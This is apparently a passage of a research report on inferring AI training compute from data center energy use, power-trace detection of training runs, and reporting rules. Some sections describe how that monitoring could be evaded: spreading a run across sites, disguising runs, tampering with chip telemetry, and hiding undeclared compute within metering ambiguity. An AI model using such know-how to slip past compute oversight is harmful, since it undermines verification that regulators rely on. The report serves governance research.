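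An operator's meter readings would replace the assumed load factor with a measured one. A 147 MW building at full power all year would use 1.29 TWh. Newkirk's modelling puts the load factor of AI training sites between 0.62 and 0.75, which would mean 0.80 to 0.97 TWh for this building. If the operator reported 0.5 TWh, an analyst would know that the building was partly empty or that many of its chips were idle.

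The few energy figures that companies publish by site could improve estimates for other sites. Microsoft's site in Boydton, Virginia, averaged 355 MW, which would mean a capacity of about 510 to 740 MW at load factors between 0.70 and 0.48. An analyst who measured the site's capacity from images could calculate its load factor, which would be a better starting point for estimating capacity at sites without published energy data.

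Electricity records could also lead analysts to sites they haven't found. Utilities know where their large customers are and how much each one uses. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) counts 54 data center customers, seven of which account for 72% of the demand, but doesn't name them on its summary page. Even a county's total would help, since Epoch AI's researchers needed to know only the county to find Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Such data would help most with small sites and with buildings whose cooling isn't visible from above.

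Utility records don't include power that a data center generates on site. Grist reports that by June 2026 about 2 GW of gas generators were powering four American data centers, including xAI's in Memphis, and that developers have proposed another 143 GW, much of which may never be built. Only the operator's meters would record all of this electricity, but the turbines are visible from above and need air-quality permits, so analysts can estimate their generating capacity.

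## How much of a data center's energy goes into one training run?

Suppose an operator published an exact meter reading for one site, 240 GWh over 100 days. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the site's chips performed about 2×10^26 FLOP in that time. If all of it went into one model, the model's training compute would be twice the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If a third went into it, the total would be 0.65×10^26 FLOP, and if 5% did, about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

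The meter reading is the same in all three cases, so an outsider needs separate evidence of the training run's share. That evidence is limited. Most of it comes from one institute, Epoch AI, and covers whole companies rather than individual sites.

### What else runs on the chips

A developer uses the same chips for research and training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before the main run, the training of models that the company never releases, and the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). They define the final training run as the job that produces the released model. When that run ends, the operator moves the chips to other work, because they cost too much to leave idle. EPRI therefore expects the power demand of large clusters to stay fairly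 continuous, even though each run lasts only a few months.

Part of training resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the work is generating those attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1 to 10% for the latter. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections.

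If reinforcement learning for one model used all 240 GWh at 10% utilisation, it would amount to only 0.56×10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore use all of the site's energy on one model and stay below the American threshold.

### How much developers spend on final runs

In August 2025, Epoch AI wrote in its summary of the white paper it prepared for EPRI that AI power is divided "roughly equally between training, experiments, and inference." The paper itself is more cautious, and the company figures it cites differ widely. Epoch AI published a newer estimate for OpenAI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026).

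| Company and period | What the figures measure | Inference | Training and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, about 2019–2021 | Energy for machine learning | 60% | 40% |
| Facebook, before 2022 | AI power capacity | 70% | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending on rented computing | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Computing used | about half | about half |

The Google and Facebook figures predate today's large language models, and the share that goes to training can change a lot in a year. Applying OpenAI's 2024 share to 2025 would have overestimated its training and experiments by about half.

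"Training" in a company's accounts also covers much more than one run. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure is one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed OpenAI spread the cost over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It added this to the $3 billion because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

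Epoch AI separately estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million. Denain and Wu put this at 9.6% of the $5 billion for research and development (R&D), which is about 7% of OpenAI's total spending on computing that year.

The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million if every assumption is at its low end and $1.2 billion if every one is at its high end, although the true cost is unlikely to be near either extreme. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They also seem to omit what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Electricity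 records for Microsoft's data centers would include that work, so the final training runs would be a smaller share of the recorded electricity than of the spending totals.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai provide better data on total spending, because they had to disclose it before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025.

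MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, which they consider too low because the R&D total still includes work on Hailuo. They had expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since those companies can copy what already works, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. With three companies in the sample, an outsider has no good basis for adjusting the share to suit a particular developer.

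Final runs probably take a larger share of the energy than of the spending, and a larger share still of the operations. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and an idle rented chip costs as much as a busy one but draws much less power. If everything else ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, and those runs used 10% of the chip-hours, they would perform 18% of the operations.

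More recent accounts are less detailed. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 gives one figure for compute and infrastructure, $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, which covers both training and serving customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training its models. That figure doesn't separate out the final training runs either.

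Company-wide shares are also a poor guide to a single site, because developers concentrate their largest runs in particular clusters. If the 240 GWh site had OpenAI's average mix for 2024, its final runs would total about 1.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI believes that GPT-4.5 trained at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and Epoch's range of chip numbers implies a draw of about 60 to 150 MW there, including cooling. During that run, probably close to 100% of the cluster's energy went into one model.

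### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. EPRI put GPT-4.5's training compute at around 2×10^26 FLOP, but called the figure uncertain because OpenAI had published little about the model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less. Meanwhile, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and its yearly R&D spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

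According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive, so that tripling its compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute did. Because post-training was so small, tripling it took little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods a developer could cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth and get the same performance.

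Epoch AI illustrates this with a budget of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training to reach the same level. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, the larger budget buys about 1.3×10^26 FLOP and the smaller one about 1.4×10^25. Two models of similar ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. The budgets are only illustrative, and Epoch AI doesn't offer the smaller one as an estimate for GPT-5.

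This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and produced a stronger model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, more compute for each experiment, and high-quality training tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. On this account, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

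All of this is inferred from outside OpenAI. The argument about time pressure would fit other decisions equally well, and the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the performance test used. It is still plausible that GPT-5 was the smaller run, because the growth in R&D spending doesn't contradict this. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

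Energy data would have led an outsider to conclude that GPT-5's final training run used more compute than GPT-4.5's, when it probably used less. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily and ran at full load, it used about 3.5 TWh in 2024 and 11 TWh in 2025. At the earlier example's 8×10^20 operations per MWh, that is 2.8×10^27 FLOP in 2024 and 8.8×10^27 in 2025. GPT-4.5 would have taken about 7% of the 2024 total. The same share of the 2025 total is 6×10^26 FLOP, three times GPT-4.5's compute.

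Extrapolating from earlier models would have been even less accurate. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if it had followed that pattern.

Epoch AI expected the share to rise. It reasoned that developers were increasing post-training so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that post-training would soon take up much of the training budget, and further gains would again require a larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If a developer's share can fall and rise again within a couple of years, the share measured for one model is weak evidence about the next.

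### Shared sites and runs across several sites

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years. Anthropic's next large training run could be in any of these companies' data centers, alongside other customers' work. SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly xAI, has its own data centers but rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a meter reading at one of them may cover the work of rival developers.

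Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An outsider who finds a large AI load and doesn't know the tenant therefore can't assume that it is a frontier developer, although it is probably more likely to be one at the largest sites.

The reverse problem arises when one run uses several sites. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models on groups of 4,096 of its own chips in multiple data centers, and Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, later said these data centers were in more than one metropolitan area. EPRI also cites reports that Google has built training clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles.

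The chips in such a run have to exchange updates often to keep one shared set of parameters. Sending updates over greater distances takes longer and requires a lot of fibre-optic cable. But the delays are short enough that, in principle, data centers thousands of miles apart could train a model together. Anthropic has predicted that by 2027 the largest runs will need networked clusters drawing 5 GW, more than most single sites can get from the grid.

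A run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP divided evenly among three sites would perform 0.5×10^26 FLOP at each, using about 61 GWh per site under the example's assumptions. An outsider with a reading from only one site might wrongly conclude that the model was below the American threshold. A site's energy use puts an upper bound on only the part of the run that takes place there, so the outsider would need readings from every site the developer used.

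Large sites also don't have to host large runs. The Indiana campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic could reach 2.2 GW and will reportedly be able to support a single massive run. EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary, or when its chips become outdated.

### When an energy total can settle a threshold question

The table combines the uncertainties about the share and the conversion for a site that used 240 GWh. The low and high conversions are the extremes calculated earlier, with H100s for the low one and the more efficient B200s for the high one.

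| Share of the energy in one run | Low conversion (10^26 FLOP) | Example (10^26 FLOP) | High conversion (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 33% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

An energy total can show that a model stayed below a threshold if even the high conversion, applied to all of the energy, gives fewer operations than the threshold. The limit is 24 GWh for the American threshold, the same figure already applied to Microsoft's sites, and 2.4 GWh for the EU's. These equal 10 MW and 1 MW for 100 days. The test works for universities and small companies, provided that the total covers all their computing, including rented chips, for the whole time they worked on the model. Chips more efficient than the B200 lower both limits, which will fall by 21 to 29% a year if efficiency keeps improving by 26 to 40% a year.

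Showing that a model passed a threshold requires a minimum for the share of the data center's energy that went into its training run. Under the low conversion, one run would have to take at least 84% of the 240 GWh to pass 10^26, and at least 8.4% to pass 10^25. If much of the run was reinforcement learning, both percentages would be higher. An outsider might know that a site had one tenant and was built for one run, as seems to have been nearly true of Goodyear, but they wouldn't learn this from the energy data.

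For the largest developers, total energy use is almost enough to establish whether any model crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to R&D and 9.6% of that went to final training runs, those runs would total about 4×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI would have had to divide this equally among more than 40 models to keep every one below the EU threshold. A model would have exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP if it used more than a quarter of the final-run compute, but the energy total doesn't show whether one did.

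For a mid-sized developer such as MiniMax, the energy total helps little in estimating the compute of a single training run. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would buy about 70 million chip-hours, which would use about 108 GWh. By the standard conversion, that is 8.8×10^25 FLOP, almost nine times the EU's threshold. But at 25% utilisation, the final runs together would total only about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, and Hailuo 02, at roughly 40% of them, would take about 0.6×10^25. An outsider with only the energy total could not have known that the largest item was probably below the threshold.

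The EU's legal definition of training compute includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which Denain and Wu count as R&D outside the final run. A share based on their figures would therefore be too low for the EU's purposes. Epoch AI also asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller model's total when the large model generates the smaller one's training data. If it did, the relevant energy might include a run that ended months earlier at another site.

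An outsider who knew how many chips a run used and when it started and ended could calculate its energy directly, without dividing up the site's total. But Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reports in its annual AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their most resource-intensive models. Frequent power readings might show when a run started and ended, if training draws power in a recognisable pattern.

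## Could detailed power readings identify training and measure it?

With several power readings a second, an outsider could probably tell that a site is running a large training job, because the job makes the site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. The same readings would be much less useful for estimating how many operations the job performed. The evidence for both claims dates mostly from 2026 and comes from simulated sites and tests on single chips.

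### What each level of detail adds

| Readings | Number in a year | What they could show about training |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 | Whether the site used enough energy for a run above a threshold |
| One a month | 12 | When the site opened or expanded |
| One an hour | 8,760 | Whether the load stays flat or follows a daily cycle |
| Two a second | about 63 million | The rhythm of a large training run |

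An annual energy total can rule out a large training run, as Microsoft's figures did for nine of its locations, but it can't confirm one. Monthly readings would show a site filling up with equipment. They might not show a run starting or ending, because other work takes over the chips immediately.

Hourly readings, which some US senators have asked for, would show how the load changes over each day. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) describes training as keeping the load near its peak for days or weeks, while the load from inference depends on when users send requests. A load that stays flat through the night is therefore a sign of training, but a weak one, because an operator can also fill the quiet hours with experiments or with jobs that don't need an immediate answer. An hourly reading also averages over about 3,600 one-second training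 cycles, which hides the changes in power within each cycle.

### Why training has a rhythm

During training, thousands of chips work on one model. Each chip calculates changes to the parameters from its own share of the data, then the chips exchange and combine their results before the next round. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so their power draw falls. No chip can start the next round until the slowest has finished, so the whole cluster follows the same cycle.

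Ko and Zhu, electrical engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, modeled this pattern using published measurements. In their model, each cycle takes about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The chips calculate for 55 to 80% of that time, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they exchange results.

In the earlier example of a 100 MW site, the computing equipment draws about 83 MW, so a 30% drop in its power would make the site's load swing by about 25 MW roughly every second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also reports swings of tens of megawatts during large training runs, with cycles of 1 to 20 seconds. Some drops happen when all the chips wait for the system to save a copy of the model.

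Engineers study these swings because they could disturb the electricity grid. Ko and Zhu cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second, which suggests that at least part of the rhythm passes through the equipment inside the site and reaches the grid.

Inference has no such common rhythm. The software that serves users adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Separate groups of servers aren't synchronized, so their fluctuations partly cancel out.

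### A detection test on simulated sites

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether an inspector could find a large training run with one power meter for a whole site. The researchers had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated them with a version of Ko and Zhu's model. The main job was training in one set of simulated sites and inference in a comparison set. In both sets, it accounted for 90% of peak computing power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

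A real run's rhythm is not perfectly steady. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a cluster by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone whose pitch drifts. Their tracker works in four steps:

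1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds each.
2. For each slice, it calculates how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It divides each result by the median for the slice and takes the logarithm, which gives the strength of that frequency.
3. It searches for the best path through the 36 slices, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is (sum of the strengths along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ 36.
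4. It flags the recording as training if the best score is above a threshold.

Subtracting the steps lowers a path's score when it jumps between frequencies. A rhythm that drifts slowly still scores well, but random noise scores lower because its strongest frequency jumps around. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold, about 0.91, so that the tracker wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings without a large run. One of their inference recordings scored 0.73.

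With 20 readings a second, the tracker found every large run when the rhythm typically wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second. At 1.5 cycles per second, the most wandering tested, it found 96%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues then ran separate simulations to find out how often the meter needed to take readings. Detection stayed near 100% at two readings a second but fell to 33% at one. At one reading every two seconds, the tracker did no better than chance.

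The meter also has to average each reading over no more than about half a second. Averaging over a full second blends the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and detection fell to 32% even with 20 readings a second. Two readings a second is the minimum, and it was enough only for a simulated meter with no filter against fast changes. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

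A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an inspector would get about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms with a second test that accumulates evidence over many recordings. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

### What the simulations leave open

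The training half of the simulation rests on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu couldn't check their model in detail against recordings from whole sites because companies keep them private. The inference half has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it from descriptions of how serving software works and have not compared it with real recordings. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, which should make training harder to find. But if inference at a real site were more rhythmic than theirs, the tracker's false alarm rate would be higher than 1%. The 1% is also a rough figure, since each threshold came from 200 simulated recordings and allowed two of them through.

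Little public data exists to fill this gap. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is an open dataset of power traces from chips that are fine-tuning language models or answering requests. It does not cover training across several servers or measure whole facilities, leaving both to future work.

Power readings from a single chip are a poor guide to those from a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues recorded one Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, during training, and the rhythm of training changed the card's 370-watt draw by only a few watts. The deep swings appear when many chips exchange results. No published measurement yet shows how much of the rhythm would reach a site's main meter.

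Other loads can look like training. Kimpson and colleagues tested five non-training loads that had a regular cycle, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Three classifiers that combined several features of the recording each labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Some ordinary AI work, such as answering a large batch of questions offline, could also be mistaken for training because the servers repeat the same steps together.

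Power use also rises and falls during fine-tuning, in cycles of about 1.4 to 3.3 seconds in Ko and Zhu's model, a range that overlaps with the slower training cycles. An inspector who found such cycles at a site where the rules allow fine-tuning couldn't tell from their frequency alone whether they came from a permitted job.

The method also applies only to training in which the chips work in sync, as they usually do for the largest models. In a further simulation, the three classifiers still identified a run when unrelated work made up half of the site's load. Deliberately disguising a run can lower the accuracy of all the detection methods in this section.

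If the tracker works as well on real sites, fast readings would help outsiders tell when a run started and ended, which was one of the previous section's problems. Suppose the 100 MW site in the earlier example, which used 240 GWh in 100 days, showed a training rhythm for only 40 of them. At a steady load, the run could have used at most 96 GWh. The standard estimate would drop from 2×10^26 FLOP to about 0.8×10^26, below the American states' threshold. But with the most generous conversion, 96 GWh could still represent 4×10^26 FLOP, so the timing alone wouldn't show whether the run crossed the threshold.

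### Sensors closer to the chip

Researchers have more real measurements from sensors on or beside individual chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

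Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not among its training examples. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step, which inference lacks. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the chip is briefly less active. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, but that is still far more than a site meter would need to detect the one-second rhythm.

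Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training without an external sensor. Once a second, they read nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from laptop chips to the B200, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they tested the classifier on a different type of data center chip from the one it learned from, which suggests that an inspector wouldn't need examples from every chip model.

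One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier but not for the simulated site meter. This is probably because the classifier combines nine signals, including how much memory a job occupies, while the site meter supplies only total power, whose rhythm the tracker has to follow. The classifier results also assume that the inspector can trust the chip's own measurements. Those readings pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, so an inspector would need chips with built-in protection against tampering.

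In a late-November study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reversed the usual approach of teaching a classifier to recognise training. He recorded a GPU's current during the work its operator had declared, and his software flagged anything that looked different. The data covered 23.4 hours on one H200 running a small language model, at about 200,000 readings a second. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

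This approach needs no examples of forbidden work, but it needs a complete record of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the reference recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip later spent idle. An inspector would notice this failure, but the monitor would be useless until someone recorded the missing work.

The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable, because Gargiulo and Kulp report accuracy across three categories of work, while the site-meter result is a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms. The chip-level evidence is stronger in that it comes from real hardware, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single H200, as did Kimpson. The chip-level methods would also be harder to apply to a whole site. One meter at the input could cover all 65,000 H100s in the 100 MW example, whereas a probe covers one chip, so inspectors would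 need thousands of probes or have to check a sample.

### Why one power trace fits many workloads

The current probes in these studies detect only changes in current, not its steady level, so they can help identify a type of work but can't measure energy. To estimate the amount of computing, an inspector needs a meter that records total energy, and even a perfect meter leaves a wide range of possible answers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the companion to their detection study, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured that range for one chip.

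The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and the number that switch depends on the calculation. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same type of calculation on an A100 in 60 variants. The cheapest operation used 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the most expensive used 19.5, about 25 times as much. Three things that they varied, and one that they could not, affect the cost:

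- The number format mattered most. Operations on 32-bit numbers used about 13.5 times as much energy as operations on 8-bit ones.
- The numbers themselves changed the cost by a factor of almost two. Multiplying by zero switches few transistors, for example.
- Where the chip fetched its data from changed the cost by only 4% in this test. The effect would probably be larger for work that depends heavily on memory.
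- The chip's clock speed and voltage might change the cost by a factor of about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues estimated this from the physics of chips because their system did not let them control the clock.

A power trace that shows 300 watts could come from a moderate number of operations that each use a lot of energy, or from a much larger number that each use little. More frequent readings don't necessarily help. If the energy per operation can change freely from moment to moment, a detailed trace contains no more information about the total number of operations than the total energy does. On real chips it can't change quite so freely, so Kimpson and colleagues think an inspector could probably learn somewhat more from a detailed trace, but they did not try to do so.

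### How much computing a reading can leave unexplained

Kimpson and colleagues express this ambiguity as a number, β. An operator declares how much work a chip did, and an inspector compares the declaration with the metered energy. β is the largest amount of undeclared computing that the inspector can't rule out from the reading, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. If β were 0, the inspector could rule out any undeclared computing, while a β of 1 would mean that the chip could have done a whole extra chip's worth of work without the reading revealing it.

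Two limits determine β. The first is energy:

undeclared operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

Overhead here is the power the card draws without doing any calculations. The second limit is time, since undeclared work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues take the smaller of the two limits, then report the level of declared work at which β is largest.

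For the A100, that level is 42% of capacity. The chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the declared work is about 131 trillion operations a second. The inspector has confirmed that this work used 16-bit numbers, but each operation could still have used from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The declared work could therefore draw between 144 and 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 watts, bringing the total uncertainty to 184 watts.

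The least energy-intensive operations measured for the undeclared work used 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts would be enough for about 361 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The time limit gives the same answer, because the chip has 58% of its time left and runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones (2 × 0.58 = 1.16).

The table shows how β falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies β to the earlier example of a 100 MW site, where H100s could perform 5.6×10^26 operations in 100 days at full speed. This column only illustrates the scale, because Kimpson and colleagues measured β for one A100 and did not work out a version for a whole site.

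| What the inspector knows or assumes | β | Undeclared computing that the reading can't rule out (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 6.5 |
| The energy the declared work uses when the inspector reruns it, and the chip's clock speed | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| Any undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model calculations in the tests | 0.071 | 0.40 |
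| The chip stayed in use the whole time, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 | 0.33 |

An inspector who reruns the declared work on their own chips can measure its energy use, which removes most of the uncertainty about it. The remaining error comes from differences between the two sets of chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%. For the table, they assumed a somewhat larger error of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They suggest that the error might be 0.2 picojoules, and β about 0.54, if the inspector's chips came from a different manufacturer.

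This step also requires the clock speed, which a power meter doesn't show. Without it, β would stay at about 1, so rerunning the work would achieve almost nothing. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method an inspector could use today to measure it, though they suggest an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal.

The last two rows are assumptions about the operator, not measurements by the inspector. The operations that use the least energy, at 0.51 picojoules each, multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. Part of a real language model running on real text used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. Using this higher figure lowers β from 0.34 to 0.071, but Kimpson and colleagues tested only two versions of the calculation and don't claim that all useful work needs this much energy.

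The lowest value would still leave room for about 0.33×10^26 FLOP at the example site, which is below the American states' threshold but more than three times the EU's. So even under the study's most favourable conditions, a large site's energy total couldn't rule out an undeclared run that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk.

These values are upper limits on the ambiguity. To find a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of jobs with the same total energy and the same declared work. In the most extreme pair, one job did additional work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true ambiguity for an inspector who knows only the energy and the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

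All the measurements used one type of chip and its built-in energy counter. A meter outside the server would also record power supply losses and the energy used for cooling, which would make overhead more uncertain. The outsiders in earlier sections know far less than this inspector, since they usually have no declaration to check.

### Why these readings require an inspector

All the estimates for site and energy meters assume that the inspector can trust the readings. In the detection study, the inspector chooses the meter, its location and how often it takes readings, and can tell if someone has tampered with it. Existing proposals for international AI agreements would provide this kind of access. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include measurements outside the chip at monitored sites.

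Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could provide separate evidence that a state is complying. Power meters are part of one layer. The others are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would use the meters to check that the declared work covers everything, and would rerun samples of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust.

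Several parts of this plan don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues say it needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and a way to predict how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster. The β study shows why that prediction is difficult. The inspectors in its second row have to rerun the work because they can't calculate its energy use precisely enough.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that classifying a chip's work from its power use was "likely difficult" when the operator was a well-resourced state. They thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them labelled examples from the same machines. Kimpson's November study supports part of that view, since his method worked well with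 recordings of declared work from the chip he was monitoring. But he tested one chip and one small model, whereas Scher and Thiergart were considering entire data centers belonging to a hostile government.

Scher and Thiergart's approach would also use power data as only one piece of evidence. Each data center would keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would check the register and calculate whether enough chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. If a meter showed a power pattern typical of training during hours registered as inference, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

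Published energy data would not allow any of these checks. No publication rule requires a company to release readings every half second, and even hourly figures would be about 7,000 times too infrequent to show the rhythm. Any published readings would come from the operator's or the utility's meter, at a point in the electrical system the outsider didn't choose. To measure the amount of computing, the outsider would also need the operator's declaration and permission to rerun the work.

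## What energy data do current and proposed rules collect, and who may see it?

Governments collect some of the electricity data that outside analysts lack, but they keep most of it confidential. The EU receives annual figures for every data center above a modest size, and the United States plans to collect similar figures from 2027. In practice, none of the rules below lets the public see a named site's electricity use unless its operator agrees. Only the EU's AI Act covers the energy used by a single model, and that figure goes to regulators.

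| Rule and status in early December 2026 | Who reports | Energy data | Level of detail | Who sees the individual figures | What the public could infer about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center database, in force | Data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power | Total energy, IT energy, installed IT power | One site, one year | European Commission and national authorities | A loose ceiling for a whole country |
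| EU AI Act, Annex XI, in force | Developers of general-purpose models | Energy and compute of the model | One model, no location | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| US pilot surveys, 2026, voluntary | 196 companies in three regions | Electricity use, energy sources, server and cooling data | At least one site per company | Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Nothing so far |
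| Form EIA-872, proposed | About 1,400 data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity | Energy use and site characteristics | One site, one year | EIA, for statistics only | A loose ceiling for the whole country |
| Form EIA-861, in force, with a reported change | Utilities | Electricity sales by type of customer | One utility in one state, one year | Anyone, as utility totals | After the change, data centers' total use in a utility's area |
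| PJM large load registry, since October 2026 | Utilities, for customers of at least 50 MW at one location | Which customers are that large | One site | PJM, the regional grid operator | Nothing, unless PJM publishes it |
| Texas audit, under way | More than 400 data center projects | Energy and water use, among over 250 questions | One site | The state's grid operator, and anyone if the operator agrees | The scale of the sites that volunteer |

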